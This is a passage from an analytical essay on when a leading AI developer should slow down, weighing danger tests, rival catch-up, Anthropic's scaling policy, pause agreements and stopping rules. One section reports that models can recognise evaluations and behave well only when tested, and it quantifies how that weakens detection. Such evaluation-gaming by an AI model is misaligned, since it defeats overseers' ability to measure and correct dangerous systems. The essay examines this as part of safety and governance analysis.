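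A weaker test justifies a much shorter wait. If it catches danger only half the time, its value falls from 2.6 points to 1.2, and the longest worthwhile wait falls from 3.4 months to 1.6. If it catches danger less than about 23 percent of the time, with the same rate of false alarms, the leader should carry on even after an alarm, so the test has no value.

A better test, which catches 95 percent of dangers and raises false alarms 5 percent of the time, is worth 4.0 points, so the leader could wait almost two months longer for it than for the original test.

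### What each kind of evidence costs

How much risk a month of waiting adds depends on whether the leader learns by watching the systems it already has, studying them during a pause, or building stronger ones.

Watching existing systems usually uses less of the margin than other ways of learning. When Anthropic searched its old test runs in July 2026, it found three break-ins by the next day, without training a new model or using up a month of margin. The models in use are still dangerous while their developer watches them, but they would have been in use anyway.

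This evidence can take time to arrive, though. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, allows for side effects that appear only after a delay, and for new information that changes the meaning of old signals. Anthropic's case is an example of the second, because the company looked for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own. Watching today's systems may also reveal little about dangers that appear only in stronger ones.

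Studying systems during a pause uses up margin. If the margin is twelve months and every month is equally useful, a month spent on a false alarm loses half a point, a twelfth of the 6 points for the whole margin. With an 85 percent chance that there is no danger, the expected loss from pausing is about 0.43 points a month, compared with 0.75 from continuing capability work. For a two-month test, the expected loss is therefore about 0.85 points with a pause and 1.5 points without one. At a 15 percent chance of danger, the leader should not commit its whole margin, but it may well be right to pause while it waits for the test result.

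For this to work, the pause has to remove at least 57 percent of the monthly risk. Pausing training alone won't do that if the main danger is a model already in use.

A pause can also show how well safety research works, which Gan treats as the central unknown. If a regulator knew that research was as productive as he assumes, it could choose the plan under which customers lose 4.1 percent of five years' services instead of the one under which they lose 13 percent.

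Building a stronger system may be the only way to find out how stronger systems behave, but it creates the danger the developer wants to measure. In the example, even conclusive evidence would be worth only 4.5 points, 1.9 more than the original test. The better evidence isn't worth it if the training run would add more than about 13 points of risk when danger is present. The developer also can't unlearn how to build the system, and a thief may steal the new model before the tests are finished. A smaller step in capability would add less risk but would probably teach the developer less.

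### Launching according to test results

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds repeated tests to Bostrom's model of a pause before launch. The developer does not know how risky its system is. The probability that a launch ends in catastrophe starts at one of seven levels (1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent), all equally likely, and safety work then lowers it. Each time the risk falls by another 20 percent, the developer tests the system. The probability that the system fails the test equals its current risk.

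One such test is weak evidence. If the system exists from the start, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent by the first test, about two months in. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. But the test barely distinguishes a system with a 10 percent risk from one with a 20 percent risk, since they pass 90 and 80 percent of the time, respectively.

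Bostrom works backwards from the end of the period to find the best policy for launching or waiting at each date, given the test results so far. In one scenario, the system exists from the start and, after a burst of about sixteen months, safety work lowers the risk by 5 percent a year for five years and by 2 percent a year after that. Without tests, the best plan is to launch after 3.9 years, whatever the true risk. With tests, the average wait ranges from 1.4 years for a system with a starting risk of 1 percent to 8.9 years for one with a starting risk of 99 percent.

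The eight scenarios differ in how long the system takes to build and in how fast safety work proceeds outside the burst and the final phase. In the final phase, the risk falls by 2 percent a year in every scenario. The waits below begin once the system is built.

| Years until the system exists | Yearly fall in risk outside the burst and the final phase | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
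|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% |

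Tests lengthen the average wait in half of the scenarios and shorten it in the other half. In two scenarios they slightly raise the risk at launch, because good results let the developer launch sooner. The lives saved by the shorter wait outweigh the added risk.

The overall gains are small, between 0.06 and 3.6 percent of expected utility (roughly, the value of people's expected years of life). Bostrom attributes this partly to how rare and insensitive the tests are. The gain is smallest when twenty years of fast safety work come before the system. By then even the riskiest type has fallen from 99 to about 12 percent, so hardly any result would change the decision. (The paper describes the seven levels as the risk when the system first exists, but its results fit only if they are the risk before that earlier safety work.)

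Most of these waits would be too long for a leader with a twelve-month margin. The leader would see the first test after about two months and the second after about seven, but the third only after about a year and a half.

Bostrom adds that tests have value only if decision-makers let the results affect the launch. OpenAI's monitoring alert of June 2026 was correct, but it did not reduce the risk at the time because the test run continued.

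### Adopting a technology while learning its harms

Economists have asked a similar question about how quickly firms across an economy should adopt a new technology while society is still finding out whether it is harmful.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that adoption should be gradual, slow at first and faster later. In their model, a new technology makes output grow faster but may lead to a disaster, after which some of the sectors that use it cannot switch back. Society learns simply because time passes. If $\mu_0$ is the initial probability that a disaster is coming and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the odds after $t$ quiet years are

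$$\frac{\mu_t}{1-\mu_t}=\frac{\mu_0}{1-\mu_0}\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The paper's numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance that the technology will ever cause a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, that chance falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. A sector should adopt the technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. If half of the sectors using it would be unable to switch back, with damages of one to five times their output, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8 percent.

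In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with capability, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future much more valuable, so a short delay now matters less by comparison. If the damage is small relative to the output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrative, and one reason they are so long is that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain nothing. By the paper's formula, even the least dangerous sector would adopt it only after about 18 years in the slower-growth case and 9 in the faster one. The result also depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back after a disaster, each should adopt the technology as soon as it became more productive than the old one.

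*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) questions the assumption that people learn just by waiting. It compares "lab learning", which needs no real-world use, with learning by doing, in which wider use makes any harm more likely to show up. In the table, an optimist is someone who would adopt the technology even if nothing more could be learned, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

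| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that full adoption brings a benefit $b$ of 1 per period and that the damage $d$, if the technology is harmful, is 4. There are two periods, and the second counts 90 percent as much as the first ($\delta = 0.9$). Without learning, adoption pays if harm is less than 25 percent likely. If people learn by doing and can reverse course, it pays up to

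$$\frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}=\frac{1.9}{4.9}\approx 39\%.$$

(Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his expression for the expected benefit gives a plus.) Someone who thinks harm is 35 percent likely should adopt the technology for one period to find out, and give it up if harm appears.

If adoption is irreversible, learning moves both optimists and pessimists towards partial adoption. With the same numbers, an optimist who puts harm at 20 percent should begin at about 70 percent of full adoption instead of 100, and a pessimist who puts it at 28 percent should begin at about 40 percent instead of zero.

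The argument works best for harms that depend on how people use AI. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. But a loss of control could begin inside a company before release, and the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself, whereas Gans's model always includes a second period in which people can use what they learned. The model therefore gives a better reason to release an existing AI system gradually than to train a much stronger one.

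Gans also finds that when people learn by using a reversible technology, better protection against harm reduces the value of learning. In the worked example, if stronger containment cut the loss from a missed danger from 30 points to 15, the value of the original test would fall from 2.6 points to 0.8.

*Technology Speed Limits* models a company that learns both as time passes and as it scales up its technology, but cannot scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may suffer less from the harms or gain more from the benefits than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the technology can advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself with only its own information.

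A company that stays below the cap may know something bad, or may want more evidence before it takes a step it can't reverse. That caution has *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open, which benefits society too. A company that wants to exceed the cap might have good news or might care less about the harm, and the regulator cannot tell which. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive limit gives the best worst-case guarantee whatever the company knows and whichever of these preferences it has. It is also the only rule with that guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to replace later. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar result for caps that tighten or loosen with the regulator's beliefs.

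A cap with a worst-case guarantee is not necessarily the best rule on average. To decide how fast to go, the regulator still has to judge how likely and how bad the harm would be. The cap can account for safety research that makes the technology less harmful over time, but the regulator then also has to judge how quickly that research works.

All three models support holding back when adoption is irreversible and useful evidence will arrive anyway. They support the slowest adoption when time alone brings that evidence, damage grows with capability, and delay loses little of the benefit. If people can learn only through use, they need to take some steps toward adoption, and small steps are safer than large ones. None of the models includes a rival, so they leave out the margin a leader uses up while it waits.

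### How informative current tests are

Gans says lab learning works when what is studied behaves the same way in real use. AI models may not, because they can sometimes recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 transcripts to check whether models could tell tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

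A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better because of it. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report it published with the model, gives stronger evidence of this effect. When researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

In the worked example, if three in eight of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise it and behave well, the share of dangerous models it catches falls from 80 to 50 percent. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous then rises from 4 to 10 percent. Running the test again may not help much, since a model that recognised it once will probably do so again.

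Capability tests have a different problem when models reach the top of the scale. Developers often use them to rule out danger, reasoning that a model that can't do a hard task can't do the harm that depends on it. Once nearly every new model scores high, the test can no longer rule out that harm. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reported that the model had reached the ceiling of most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of its staff to judge whether the model had crossed the next danger threshold.

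In the example, a test near its ceiling catches most dangers but raises many false alarms. Nobody has measured these rates for real tests, so the figures below only show how much each problem could matter.

| Test | Dangers caught | False alarms | Expected loss | Value of the test | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive | 100% | 0% | 0 | 4.5 | 6 months |
| Original example | 80% | 20% | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.4 months |
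| Some dangerous models recognise it | 50% | 20% | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 months |
| Near its ceiling | 90% | 70% | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 months |
| At its ceiling | 100% | 100% | 4.5 | 0 | None |

A leader that overestimates its test may wait too long. Suppose it believes the test catches 80 percent of dangers and waits the full 3.4 months, but the test catches only 50 percent. Its expected loss, including the risk during the wait, is then about 5.9 points, compared with 4.5 if it had carried on without the test.

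Waiting for a better test can still make sense. If a harder version of a test near its ceiling restored the original 80 and 20 percent, it would add 2.1 points of value, enough to justify waiting up to 2.8 more months at the same monthly risk.

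## What a held lead is worth when rivals are catching up

Rivals keep working while the leader holds its margin unspent, and if they close part of the gap, the leader loses some of the months it saved. The calculations so far do not include this loss, because they treat an unspent margin as fixed until the leader needs it.

### Keeping a choice open

Economists first studied this kind of problem for land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked when it makes sense to build on a natural area that nobody could restore. They found that an irreversible step has to be better than both doing nothing and waiting to decide with more knowledge. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, applies the idea to companies. As Tewari (2026) summarizes the result in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company should generally demand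 more than a positive expected profit before it makes an investment it can't reverse.

Suppose a dam brings a gain of 10 if demand for power grows and a loss of 8 if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. Building now is worth 1 on average, which is better than never building. But if the owner can wait a year and build only if demand grows, the average rises to 5. The option value of waiting is 4, the difference between 5 and the best the owner can do by deciding today. If a year's delay loses more than 4, the owner should build now.

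If an AI leader slows down for a false alarm, it can't regain the months of lead it used, so it has reason to wait. But a catastrophe can't be undone either, which is a reason to use those months to slow down.

Climate policy has the same structure. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), Pindyck compares the money society sinks into cutting emissions, which it can't recover if warming turns out to be mild, with environmental damage it can't repair. The sunk money is a reason to wait, the lasting damage is a reason to act early, and either can outweigh the other. But irreversibility matters only if someone might later want to undo the step. Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that lasting emissions restrict later choices only if people would want to emit less than nothing once they knew more.

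The chance that the leader will want the spent months back is $q$, the chance of a later danger. The threshold $q/(1+q)$ already includes that loss, so raising the threshold further because "spent months are irreversible" counts the same loss twice.

The prospect of learning more can be a reason for either more or less caution now. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) studied people whose consumption today may harm them later, when they will know more about the danger. Better knowledge will help them adapt, which gives them less reason to cut consumption now, but cutting it also leaves them freer to respond to bad news. In a standard version of the model, with no added limits on reversing course, the prospect of learning calls for more caution today only if people would gladly accept an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption. Many economic models assume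 they would refuse that bet. Nobody knows what the equivalent bet would be when the loss is human extinction.

Whether the leader should pause while it waits for a test result depends on the sizes of the two losses. In the earlier example, a month of continued capability work adds 5 points of risk if danger is present, and a month's pause wastes half a point if it is not. If the pause removes all of the added risk, the leader should pause when danger is more than 0.5/5.5, or 9 percent, likely. If continued work added only 1 point a month, the threshold would be 0.5/1.5, or 33 percent.

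### A margin that shrinks

Suppose a held margin will later do only a share $s$ of the good it would do today. A false alarm then wastes less, because the leader would have lost part of the margin anyway. If delay itself does no harm, the threshold becomes

$$\frac{sq}{1+sq}.$$

In the main example, where the chance of later danger is 20 percent, a false alarm loses 3 points instead of 6 if $s$ is one half. The threshold then falls from 17 percent to 3/33, or about 9 percent. A leader whose margin is shrinking should therefore require less evidence before spending it.

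| Chance of later danger | Margin keeps its full value | Keeps three quarters | Keeps half | Keeps a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% | 27% | 20% | 11% |
| 100% | 50% | 43% | 33% | 20% |

A lower threshold also means more false alarms. If a leader slows down at a threshold just above 9 percent, about ten in eleven of its slowdowns will be false alarms. If the delay is as bad as 3 points of risk, halving the margin's later value lowers the threshold from 25 to 18 percent. With that delay, the threshold can't fall below 10 percent however fast the margin shrinks, because 10 percent is the threshold when delay is the only harm.

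$s$ depends on how much risk each remaining month removes, as well as on how many months remain. If half the months remain but each removes twice as much risk, $s$ is 1 and the threshold doesn't change. Someone who expects safety research to become much more productive can therefore accept a shrinking margin.

The leader must also be willing to use its lead later. Tewari cites a warning from research on business strategy that delaying a decision preserves an option only if someone can exercise it later. Suppose 80 percent of the lead will remain next year, but the company's board has only a 60 percent chance of agreeing to slow down then. The held margin is worth 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent, of what it is worth today. A leader that doubts it will be willing to slow down later therefore has a reason to act earlier, unless it expects clearer evidence to make it more willing.

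### How fast a follower catches up

Gan models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying. Its speed is $a + \delta G$, where $a$ is its own research, $G$ is the gap in capability and $\delta$ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. If the leader halts and $a$ stays constant, the follower catches up after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

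months. This is longer than the original lead because copying fades as the gap closes.

In the full version of the model, research speeds up as AI improves, and 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's advances. Because the follower relies so heavily on copying, the leader has a margin of 12 months. The margin would be 4.4 months against a follower with equal compute that copied nothing.

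The 81 percent figure is calculated from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time, and it is sensitive to both. In the simple version, if the catch-up time is 12 months, copying supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress with a four-month lead but only 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

The calibration also implies that the follower's own research moves only as fast as the leader's would if the leader had 1.7 percent of its compute. That seems low for a country with a chip industry and strong research groups. If the follower does more of its own research, the leader's margin shrinks. The catch-up time falls to 9.1 months if copying accounts for 61 percent of the follower's initial progress, and to 7.6 months if it accounts for 41 percent.

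A rival that depends heavily on copying doesn't shrink the margin much while the leader runs at full speed. In Gan's scenario, the catch-up time starts at 12 months and never falls below 9.9 before the leader finishes. Measured in months alone, $s$ is at least 0.83, which lowers the threshold in the main example only from 17 to 14 percent. So the race with China, if it resembles this scenario, is a fairly weak reason to spend the margin early. Competition is a much stronger reason for a single company, which usually holds first place for only a few weeks, although it may regain the lead with its next model.

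The margin shrinks faster once the leader slows down. A leader that slows without stopping can stay ahead only if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's scenario, that takes only about 0.86 percent of the leader's compute, spent on capability research. If the leader spends 0.5 percent on capability research and a quarter of its compute on safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

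A long, moderate slowdown can still use up most of the leader's margin without any visible loss of first place. If the leader puts 5 percent of its compute into capability research, it remains ahead throughout, but its catch-up time falls to 4.5 months at the lowest point, which leaves little more than a third of its original margin for an emergency.

### Slowing down late beside a racing rival

In Gan's scenario, some rules that make the leader's own systems safer make the world as a whole less safe. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent if the calculation leaves out the follower, but raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent if the follower is racing. For a rule that companies may use only older models to automate their research, the corresponding changes are from 75 to 68 percent and from 80 to 87 percent.

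Both rules hold the leader back when its systems are already very capable. The follower meanwhile draws close, so two highly dangerous programmes run at once. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points, which more than cancels the reduction in the leader's.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Shortest catch-up time | Global risk if danger ends when one country finishes | Global risk if both countries run to completion |
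|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at full speed | 9.9 months | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves compute to safety research | 0 months | 29% | 94% |
| Keeps 5% of compute in capability research and 25% in safety | 4.5 months | 41% | 86% |
| Obeys a ceiling on monthly risk | 1.5 months | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 3.9 months | 87% | 97% |

The early pause removes the most risk in the third column, but that column depends on the large assumption that the first country to finish the takeoff also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by defending everyone against unsafe systems. If the follower keeps developing AI just as dangerously as before, the leader's pause lowers the global risk by only 5 points.

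How much the follower learns from the leader then matters more than how long the leader waits. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety knowledge in addition to its own, the same twelve-month pause leaves a global risk of 47 percent instead of 94 percent. A leader that keeps its safety research secret to protect its lead could therefore lose most of the slowdown's potential benefit.

The length of the takeoff also changes the best time to pause. When Gan stretches the takeoff from 18 to 36 months, the best start for a lone pause moves from month 0 to month 14.8. Waiting until then helps the leader, but the pause still leaves a risk of 49 percent, which is worse than in the shorter takeoff.

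### Fear of being second

A company can also be tempted to release a system early because its rival might. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each decide whether to release a system now or test it first. A company that releases while its rival tests keeps more than half of the market later, as long as its system proves safe. If a system proves unsafe, the company pays damages and withdraws it.

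Suppose, with invented numbers, that each system has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe and that the two risks are moderately correlated (a correlation of 0.5). A safe system earns 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs 3. Tests are perfect, and an early release secures 70 percent of the later market. Each company can then expect the following:

| | The rival tests first | The rival releases now |
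|---|---|---|
| **The company tests first** | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| **The company releases now** | 0.32 | 0.30 |

If both companies test first, each earns 0.40. But a company that expects its rival to release now does slightly better by releasing too, and both end up with 0.30. Both outcomes are stable, so the companies may race only because each expects the other to. If an early release secured 90 percent of the market, each company would release early whatever it expected its rival to do, while at 60 percent both would test first.

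Choi and colleagues find that this kind of race is more likely when companies use similar technologies. If one company's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, so each expects a strong competitor later and has more to gain from entering first. Making companies pay for more of the damage they cause brings their joint interests closer to society's, but it doesn't by itself remove the advantage of going first.

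Competition can also delay a release. If the two systems share the same faults and tests are poor, a company can learn whether its own system is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Each company may then wait for the other to take the risk of releasing first. In the model, this can delay a release that would benefit both if they acted together.

Choi and colleagues note that learning about a system by releasing it has no value if the company can't withdraw it afterwards, so the model applies better to chatbots than to systems that might escape control.

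A government might try to remove the pressure to rush by imposing a compulsory waiting period before release. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that this would backfire, because companies would declare their models finished sooner in order to start the waiting period. The result depends on development stopping when that period starts. A regulator could avoid much of the problem by letting companies fix faults during the review, or by requiring a level of safety instead of a number of months. Qi's paper is a preliminary draft that has not been peer reviewed, but its point about the incentive to declare models finished early is sensible.

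### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic has changed its policy to take account of rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Further commitments apply where Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant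 lead over a competitor.

The policy's reasoning is that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, repeats this argument and adds that the situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

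*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) partly supports the argument. In its model, three racing companies complete the takeoff in 18 months. A common rule on research would stretch that to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If one company alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk still falls, but by much less. The model leaves out the possibility that the careful company does better safety research than the companies that overtake it, which is central to Anthropic's case.

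GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that an unconditional promise to pause gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because doing so could force a pause. A promise to pause only while holding a significant lead may create a similar temptation, because a company that doesn't want to pause can decide that its lead is not significant.

An Anthropic insider who pushed for the revised policy writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers made none. A commenter on LessWrong replies that the old policy read as unconditional, and that making it conditional is a massive change. The commenter has a point, because a rival or government that relied on the old promise could expect Anthropic to slow down even to its own disadvantage, and can't expect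 that now.

The lead condition fits the idea of a margin well. But leads between companies are so short that, if "significant" means several months, the condition will rarely hold for any company. When it does hold, the lead is probably shrinking, so the company should act on weaker evidence than it would if it could keep the lead for years. The partial pauses of August 2026 show that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without having promised to, although they set it back far less than a full halt would.

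### Making the margin longer

A leader can also try to slow the follower down. In Gan's scenario, halving the follower's rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, for instance by restricting its access to chips, lengthens it to 13.5 months. If the leader pauses for as long as it can without losing first place, the global risk falls from 29 percent to 18 percent with slower copying and to 24 percent with slower research. The calculation does not account for the cost or feasibility of these measures.

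These figures probably understate the benefit of better security, because the model treats copying as a steady flow and leaves out the theft of a finished AI model, which could use up the whole margin at once.

A longer margin also makes waiting more worthwhile. If the catch-up time rises from 12 to 14.9 months and every month is equally useful, $s$ is 1.24 and the threshold in the main example rises from 17 to 20 percent. A leader that is confident in its security can reasonably ask for stronger evidence.

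An agreement between the rivals could do more than either measure, since neither would gain on the other while both stopped. For a pause of 12 months it hardly matters who joins. If both countries stop and continue their safety research, the global risk is 27 percent, compared with 29 percent if the leader stops alone. But the leader can't go on alone for much longer than that. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3. (These figures again assume that danger ends when one country finishes. If both run to completion, the 24-month pause leaves 79 percent.)

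### How long an agreement could last

Each country would still be tempted to cheat. Gan gives each an invented payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country resumes development and the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance $c$ of such a timely discovery satisfies

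$$c\cdot 1.0+(1-c)\cdot 3.2\le 2.5,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad c\ge 32\%.$$

This is enough to deter a country that only compares payoffs, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

The inspectors have to discover a secret programme before the follower catches up, and the later the programme starts, the less time they have. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a programme that starts later has more compute and needs less time. The follower could catch up in 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, in 8.6 months if it started after a year and in 5.7 months if it started after two years, even though the visible gap in capability stays the same throughout the pause.

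A shorter deadline calls for more intensive inspections, and at some point these cost more than a country gains from the agreement. With Gan's numbers this happens when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. The agreement can therefore last for 18.9 months. Other terms change the date a great deal:

| Change from the basic example | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
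| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Cooperation never starts |

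Matched safety research helps because it makes complying safer for both sides, so each has more to lose if the agreement breaks down. Cheaper inspections help most, and can even make an agreement possible between countries with equal compute. These gains still fall short of what some proposals need, such as Plan A, an earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause for five years.

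The dates are examples rather than forecasts. No data support the payoffs or the cost of inspections. Gan doesn't model repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier, or false accusations, which could make it harder. He also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is enough to decide the race. But in his own simulation, the leader still finishes the takeoff first when it resumes on schedule after 36 months, even though a follower that cheated from the start passed it during the freeze.

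The basic example also uses milder risks than the rest of the scenario. With the scenario's own 80 percent risk from an immediate race, the leader would at first rather let a cheating rival advance than restart the race, so its threat to respond isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of joint safety research, when a race is safe enough, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

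The agreement has a time limit because compute keeps growing. If the countries also agreed to stop adding chips, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling and, in this model, the time limit would disappear. Inspectors would then have to look for hidden data centres as well as hidden training runs.

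## Rules for when to stop waiting

A leader that waits for evidence can always find a reason to wait for more. It can guard against this with a stopping rule, by deciding in advance which evidence will end the wait. Engineers have used such rules since the 1920s to detect when a factory process has gone wrong, and AI companies' safety frameworks contain rougher versions.

### Comparing today with one step later

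Mathematicians call the search for the best rule *optimal stopping*. The calculation starts from the last date when new information can arrive and works backwards. At each date, the leader compares the expected loss from acting now with the expected loss from waiting one more step and then choosing well.

In the earlier example, a false alarm adds 6 points of risk, a missed danger adds 30, and a test catches 80 percent of dangers with 20 percent false alarms. Suppose independent test results arrive after one month and after two, with none after that. If danger is present, each month of waiting takes 5 points off the 30-point reduction in risk that an immediate slowdown could bring.

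After the second result, a slowdown can save only 20 points, so the leader should slow down if the probability of danger is above 6/26, or 23 percent. One month earlier, the leader also has to consider the result still to come. If the probability of danger started at 15 percent and the first test raised an alarm, it is now 41 percent. The expected loss is 5.6 points from slowing down immediately and 6.5 from waiting for the second test, so the leader should not wait. Before the first test, waiting has an expected loss of 2.5 points, compared with 4.5 for carrying on regardless and 5.1 for slowing down.

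The same calculation gives a threshold for each date:

| Date | Results still to come | Slow down if danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 36% |
| After one month | 1 | 35% |
| After two months | 0 | 23% |

A leader that puts the chance of danger at 25 percent should wait for the two test results. But if it learns that both tests have been cancelled, today's threshold drops to 17 percent and it should slow down immediately, even though it has learned nothing new about the danger.

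### Testing until the answer is clear

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for deciding when to stop repeating a test. The tester keeps a running score and stops when it crosses an upper or lower limit, rather than fixing the number of tests beforehand. With the test above, each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by four and each pass divides them by four. On a natural logarithmic scale, an alarm adds 1.39 to the score and a pass subtracts 1.39.

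For error rates of about 5 percent in each direction, Wald's limits are $\pm\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about ±2.94. Two alarms are just too few to reach the upper limit, so the tester stops once one kind of result leads the other by three. This rule takes about five tests on average and gives the wrong answer 1.5 percent of the time. A tester who fixed the number of tests in advance and went with the majority result would need eleven to do as well.

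Wald's test assumes that the system was either dangerous all along or never dangerous. A company that keeps training its models has a different problem, because a safe one may become dangerous during training.

### When danger begins at an unknown date

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review the methods for this case. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a basic version in the 1960s. If the change happens at an unknown time $\nu$ and the alarm sounds at time $T$, the loss is

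$$P(T<\nu)+\lambda\,E[(T-\nu)^+].$$

The first term is the chance of a false alarm, and the second adds $\lambda$ for each period between the change and the alarm. If a false alarm loses 6 points and each month of unnoticed danger loses 5, $\lambda$ is 5/6 per month. Shiryaev proved that if a change that has not happened yet has the same chance of happening in each period, the best rule is to sound the alarm once the probability that it has happened passes a fixed level. If that level is 80 percent, at most one alarm in five will be false.

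The probability of danger rises and falls with the evidence. Suppose a company normally has one serious incident a week, danger would double the rate, and there is a 1 percent chance each week that danger begins. If the company currently puts the probability of danger at 5 percent, a week with four incidents would raise it to 27 percent, and a week with none would lower it to 2 percent.

Shiryaev's loss penalizes an alarm two years too early the same as one a week too early. Halme and Koivunen also describe a version that penalizes an early alarm more the earlier it comes, and under some conditions the same kind of rule is still best. This version suits AI better, because a slowdown shortly before danger arrives has probably produced safety work that still applies.

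Both versions need a prior probability for when danger will begin, which people disagree about strongly. The *running-sum test* (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced for quality control, does without one. Each week it adds the logarithm of how much more likely that week's evidence is if danger has begun than if it has not. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up credit that would hide a later change. For $k$ incidents in a week, the sum becomes

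$$W_{new}=\max\{0,\;W_{old}+k\ln 2-1\}.$$

Two incidents add 0.386 and a week without any subtracts 1. Once the rate has doubled to two a week, the sum therefore rises by 0.386 a week on average. When false alarms are rare, the average delay before the alarm is about

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{0.386}\text{ weeks},$$

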